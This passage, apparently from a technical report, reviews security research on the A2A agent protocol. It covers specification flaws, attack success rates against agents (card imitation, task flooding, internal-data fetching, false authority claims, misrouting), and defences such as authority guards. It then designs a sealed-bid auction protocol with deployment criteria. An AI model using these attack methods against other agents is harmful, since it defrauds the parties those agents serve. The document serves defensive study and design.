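In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for ways a fully compliant agent could defeat one of the A2A specification's own security goals, even with every optional safeguard switched on. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 statements, and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. Searching this map produced 16 candidates. Manual review removed one duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented, leaving eleven.

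Four of the eleven bear directly on a sealed auction:

- A context has no owner. Any logged-in client that knows a context's identifier can start a task in it and get a reply that draws on another client's conversation. If the seller's agent has discussed one buyer's offer in a context, the other buyer may be able to learn the offer before bidding.
- Nobody verifies skills. A rogue agent could advertise itself as an escrow service, and a signed card wouldn't expose the lie.
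- Identity gets lost when agents delegate. Each agent knows only the agent that called it, so a buyer's agent may receive a request for credentials without knowing who in the chain wants them.
- A task can wait for input forever. A party that leaves at this point can tie up the others unless the designer adds a deadline.

Lotfi and colleagues confirmed the first three with formal models and didn't attack live systems. A developer can close these gaps without waiting for a new version of A2A, for example by tying each context to the client that created it. But A2A is designed to hide each agent's inner workings from its partners, so a buyer can't see whether the seller's developer has closed them.

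### Attacks on running systems

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attacked running systems in *A2ASecBench*. They took the A2A project's official sample code, in which a host agent coordinates three remote agents, and adapted it for travel, healthcare and finance. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The researchers tried six kinds of attack and repeated four of them with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source safety filter, in front of the host.

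| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating another agent's card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Hiding what an agent can really do | 100% | Not tested |
| Filling the system with unfinished tasks | 100% | 85–91% |
| Trapping agents in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
| Getting an agent to fetch internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
| Returning documents that contain scripts | 100% | 91–94% |

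The first row comes closest to testing whether an agent can notice a fraud. Models had to pick the genuine card from a set that also held ten altered copies. An agent choosing at random would fail 91% of the time, and five models failed about 82% of the time on average, so reading the cards helped very little. Checking a signature against a known key would identify the genuine card without relying on the model's judgement.

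The filter did best against requests for internal data, which contain recognisable addresses. It did poorly when each message looks harmless and the damage comes from the pattern, such as hundreds of tasks that all wait for input. Li and colleagues recommend limiting how many unfinished tasks each client can have and how often agents can pass a task around. They didn't measure how well these limits work.

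The 100% figures come from unhardened demonstration code, and some of the tests were easy to fail. For example, a script attack counted as a success once the document reached the client agent, whether or not a browser then ran the script. Evidence on defences is limited across the field. Mao and colleagues found 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence.

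### Valid messages, unauthorised outcomes

An attack that gets past one agent may still fail at the next. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) followed attacks through long tasks to see which ones changed the result. Their attacker was a legitimate participant with a valid login and ordinary rights.

In one of their examples, a coordinating agent needs to know whether a batch of payments has approval. A malicious service changes its own description so that the coordinator picks it as the source. The service then reports that the batch has approval, and a payment agent prepares the money for transfer. Every message follows the protocol, but the service had no authority to approve anything. Liu and colleagues therefore define an authorised use with two conditions:

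authorised use = valid under the protocol AND permitted by the task

A2A can check the first condition. The second depends on who may decide what in this particular piece of business.

The researchers wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in each pair had the same goal, roles and tools, and differed only in one thing that the attacker controlled. The pairs were split evenly among A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The researchers ran all the agents on one model at a time, using MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the range of the three models' averages.

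| Standard | Attacks that succeeded at the first step | Share of those that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98–100% | 83–86% |
| ANP | 87–92% | 63–81% |
| BCS | 72–91% | 82–97% |

How often an attack succeeded (first column) is a poor predictor of how often its successes changed the outcome (second column). On ANP, attackers delivered false claims of authority in 89% to 97% of attempts, but other agents acted on only 7% to 19% of those claims. Attacks that sent messages to the wrong recipient succeeded less often, in 57% to 67% of attempts, but 93% to 100% of the successes changed the outcome. For GPT-5.6 Terra, multiplying the two rates suggests that false claims did harm in roughly 11% of attempts and misrouting in 53%. A later agent can question a claim before acting on it, but it can't recall a message already sent to the wrong recipient.

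Some agents protected the task by asking for more evidence, refusing an action that lacked proof of authorisation, or writing a small program to check a suspicious service. This shows that current models can catch a false claim of authority without being warned. But the success rates count all these responses together, so they don't show how often an agent recognised an attack and how often it was just following a cautious routine.

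Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks at each handover whether the sender has the authority that the next step requires. For example, it can let an agent read a result without letting that result authorise a payment. In 195 pairs of finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard cut the share of attempts that succeeded at the first step from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that changed the outcome from 65.5% to 31.2%. This implies that harmful outcomes fell from roughly 56% of attempts to 17%. With the guard, both versions ran to the end in 95.1% of pairs, down from 99.8%, and in 76.7% for one kind of attack on BCS.

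The guard helped more in some settings than in others. On ANP it halved the number of misrouted messages, but every one that got through still changed the outcome. The guard used MiniMax-M3 to judge unclear cases, and because the agents ran on the same model, it may miss the same problems they do.

The study also found that another model identified the guilty agent much more accurately when the logs showed how messages led to decisions. With only the protocol's own records, the model scored 29.7% on a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. It scored 95.5% when the records also linked who chose each participant, who actually received each message, which agent first relied on it and what changed as a result. On A2A alone, the score rose from 20% to 100%. A2A's ordinary records show what agents sent, but often not which message led to which decision.

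### Checking the rules while agents negotiate

Software can check the rules of a negotiation in a similar way. Albayaydh and Zhao wrote such rules as constraints on A2A messages. In their bargaining protocol, for instance, each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody can change the deadline once bargaining starts. In their sealed auction, no bid may reach another bidder before bidding closes, and each bid revealed later must match its hash.

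A program between the agents checks every message before passing it on. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error notice. If a message is valid but odd, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program passes it on and marks it for review. It also records everything.

Their auction format also reveals bids too early. Each bid message contains both the hash and the bid, so the auctioneer reads every bid before bidding closes. The hash stops bidders from changing their bids but doesn't stop the auctioneer from leaking them. Bidders that don't trust the auctioneer should send only the hash until bidding closes. Whoever runs the checking program may also be able to read the messages, so the audit table should list them with the other readers.

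Albayaydh and Zhao tested the checker with two small Llama models, each bargaining with a copy of itself over two goods. All negotiations ended in a deal when the format was fixed, compared with about 97% for one model and 93% for the other when it wasn't. Adding the checker barely changed the average value of the deals but made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, where the standard deviation fell from 15% to 8% of the best possible total.

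In the auction, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. In all 30 trials with each model, the item went to the bidder that valued it most, which is the efficient outcome. That bidder bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

These errors did little harm because no rival valued the item above 65. If a rival's valuation had been closer to the bidder's, the errors could have made the bidder lose the item or overpay. A monitor that checked only who won would have rated the two models equally. The rule checker would not have flagged the errors either, because a foolish bid is still a valid message. It also can't catch misleading claims in free text. A company that switches models should therefore retest the bidding, even if the rules and the checker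 stay the same.

### A complete protocol for two sealed offers

The protocol below applies these lessons to the laptop auction. Agents A and B each make one offer of at most $5,000, and the agent with the higher offer wins and pays that amount. An operator independent of both retailers and the seller runs the server, keeps the clock and holds the deposits.

| Step | What happens | Exploits it blocks | Who enforces it |
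|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent logs in with a key that the operator has linked to one approved company | Imitated Agent Cards, and one company bidding under two names | Code, after people have approved the companies |
| Agreed rules | Both agents sign the same rules file, which includes a session number | Changing or misquoting the rules later | Code compares the files; the model can object before signing |
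| Deposits | Each retailer pays $5,000 to the operator | Leaving for free, and winning without paying | Code |
| Commitments | Each agent chooses an offer, and a tool sends only its hash | Reading or copying a rival's offer, and changing one's own | The model chooses the amount; code checks the budget and creates the hash |
| Deadline | At noon the operator publishes both hashes together | Late offers and early openings | Code |
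| Opening | By 6 p.m. each tool reveals its agent's offer and random number; an unopened offer loses, and so does its deposit | Backing out after seeing the rival's offer | Code |
| Settlement | Code names the winner and takes the price from its deposit; the seller gets the money after delivery | Invented results, non-payment and non-delivery | Code, with a named person for disputes about the goods |
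| Log | Every party keeps signed copies of the messages and a record of what each decision relied on | Denials, and different stories told to different bidders | Code |

Suppose the pallet is worth $8,000 to A's retailer and $6,000 to B's, so A offers $4,000 and B offers $3,000. At noon both agents see two hashes and learn nothing from them. A's tool opens its offer first, so B's side knows that it has lost, but it can't change its own offer, and refusing to open it would cost $5,000 and gain nothing. After delivery the seller receives $4,000 from A's deposit. A's retailer gets the other $1,000 back, and B's retailer gets back its full $5,000. Even if neither agent notices that posting first in the chat let the other exploit it, an agent in A's position can again expect to gain $3,200 on average, compared with $1,600 when it had to post first.

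The protocol deliberately gives the model a small role. The model decides how much to offer, and it can read the proposed rules and raise an objection with its principal. Code handles every step that must happen the same way each time. Messages between the parties have fixed fields and no free text, so a rival can't insert instructions or coax an agent into revealing its limit.

The rules file also has to cover the awkward cases:

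- If only one hash has arrived by noon, the operator cancels the auction and returns both deposits. Otherwise A could knock B's server offline in the morning and win with a very low offer. The drawback is that either bidder can block a sale for free, so the operator should exclude a company that does this repeatedly.
- A forfeited deposit goes to neither the rival nor the seller, so neither can collect it by making B miss the deadline. A may still gain if B crashes after noon, because B's higher offer would no longer count, so the tools have six hours to open the offers and a backup each.
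- If the offers are equal, the operator adds the two random numbers. A wins if the sum is even and B wins if it is odd. The hashes fixed both numbers before either side could see the other's.
- The operator pays the seller only when a carrier or inspector named in the rules confirms delivery. A message that claims delivery isn't enough, and neither is an A2A task marked "completed".

Opening the offers exposes how much the loser values the pallet. The best offer is half of what the pallet is worth to the bidder, so A can double B's $3,000 and learn that B's retailer would gain $6,000 from such a pallet. Companies that expect to meet again may prefer to open their offers only to the operator, but they then have to trust it to name the right winner.

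The protocol can't stop two retailers from agreeing in private to offer very little. It also ties up $10,000 in deposits for a sale of a few thousand dollars. For small purchases, a reputable marketplace could collect both offers privately, as long as it has nothing to gain from leaking them.

### When to approve a deployment

A person who has to approve an exchange like this should ask for evidence on each of these points:

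1. The designer has written down what the intended game should give each party, and has calculated each party's exploitability under the real rules. The principal accepts any loss that remains.
2. The protocol still protects the principal when a simple script replaces the model. In a test from both seats, a rival script that reacts to any offer it can see finds nothing to react to.
3. Nobody can switch off the checks. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found integrity failures and data leaks in ACP, another agent standard, when its configuration wasn't strict.
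4. The attack tests include insiders with valid logins, and they measure whether money, goods or information ended up in the wrong hands.
5. Honest exchanges still finish. The designer has measured how many fail because of the safeguards, and what those failures cost.
6. Somebody who has only the log can identify which agent caused a fault that the testers planted.
7. Code limits how much the principal can lose in one session, and a named person can stop a payment.

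The number of tests should match the stakes. If 300 attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. With $5,000 at risk, that would mean an average loss of up to about $50 per attacked auction. This may be acceptable for a pallet of laptops that brings in $3,200 on average, but it would be far too much for an agent that makes thousands of purchases with a profit of $20 each.

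A protocol should be rejected if it has any of these faults, however well the agents score on other tests: a safeguard works only if the model recognises a trick, someone who sees the offers early can profit from them, a party can withdraw without penalty after seeing the result, or one company can bid under two names. A designer can fix each fault by changing the rules or the code, so there is no reason to rely on the agents to cope with it.

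Approval should lapse when the model, the rules or the message standard changes, and the operator should repeat the script test and a sample of the attacks before any agent makes another offer. Version 1.0 of A2A, for example, changed the message format, and Ghumare warns that companies will run old and new versions side by side while they migrate.
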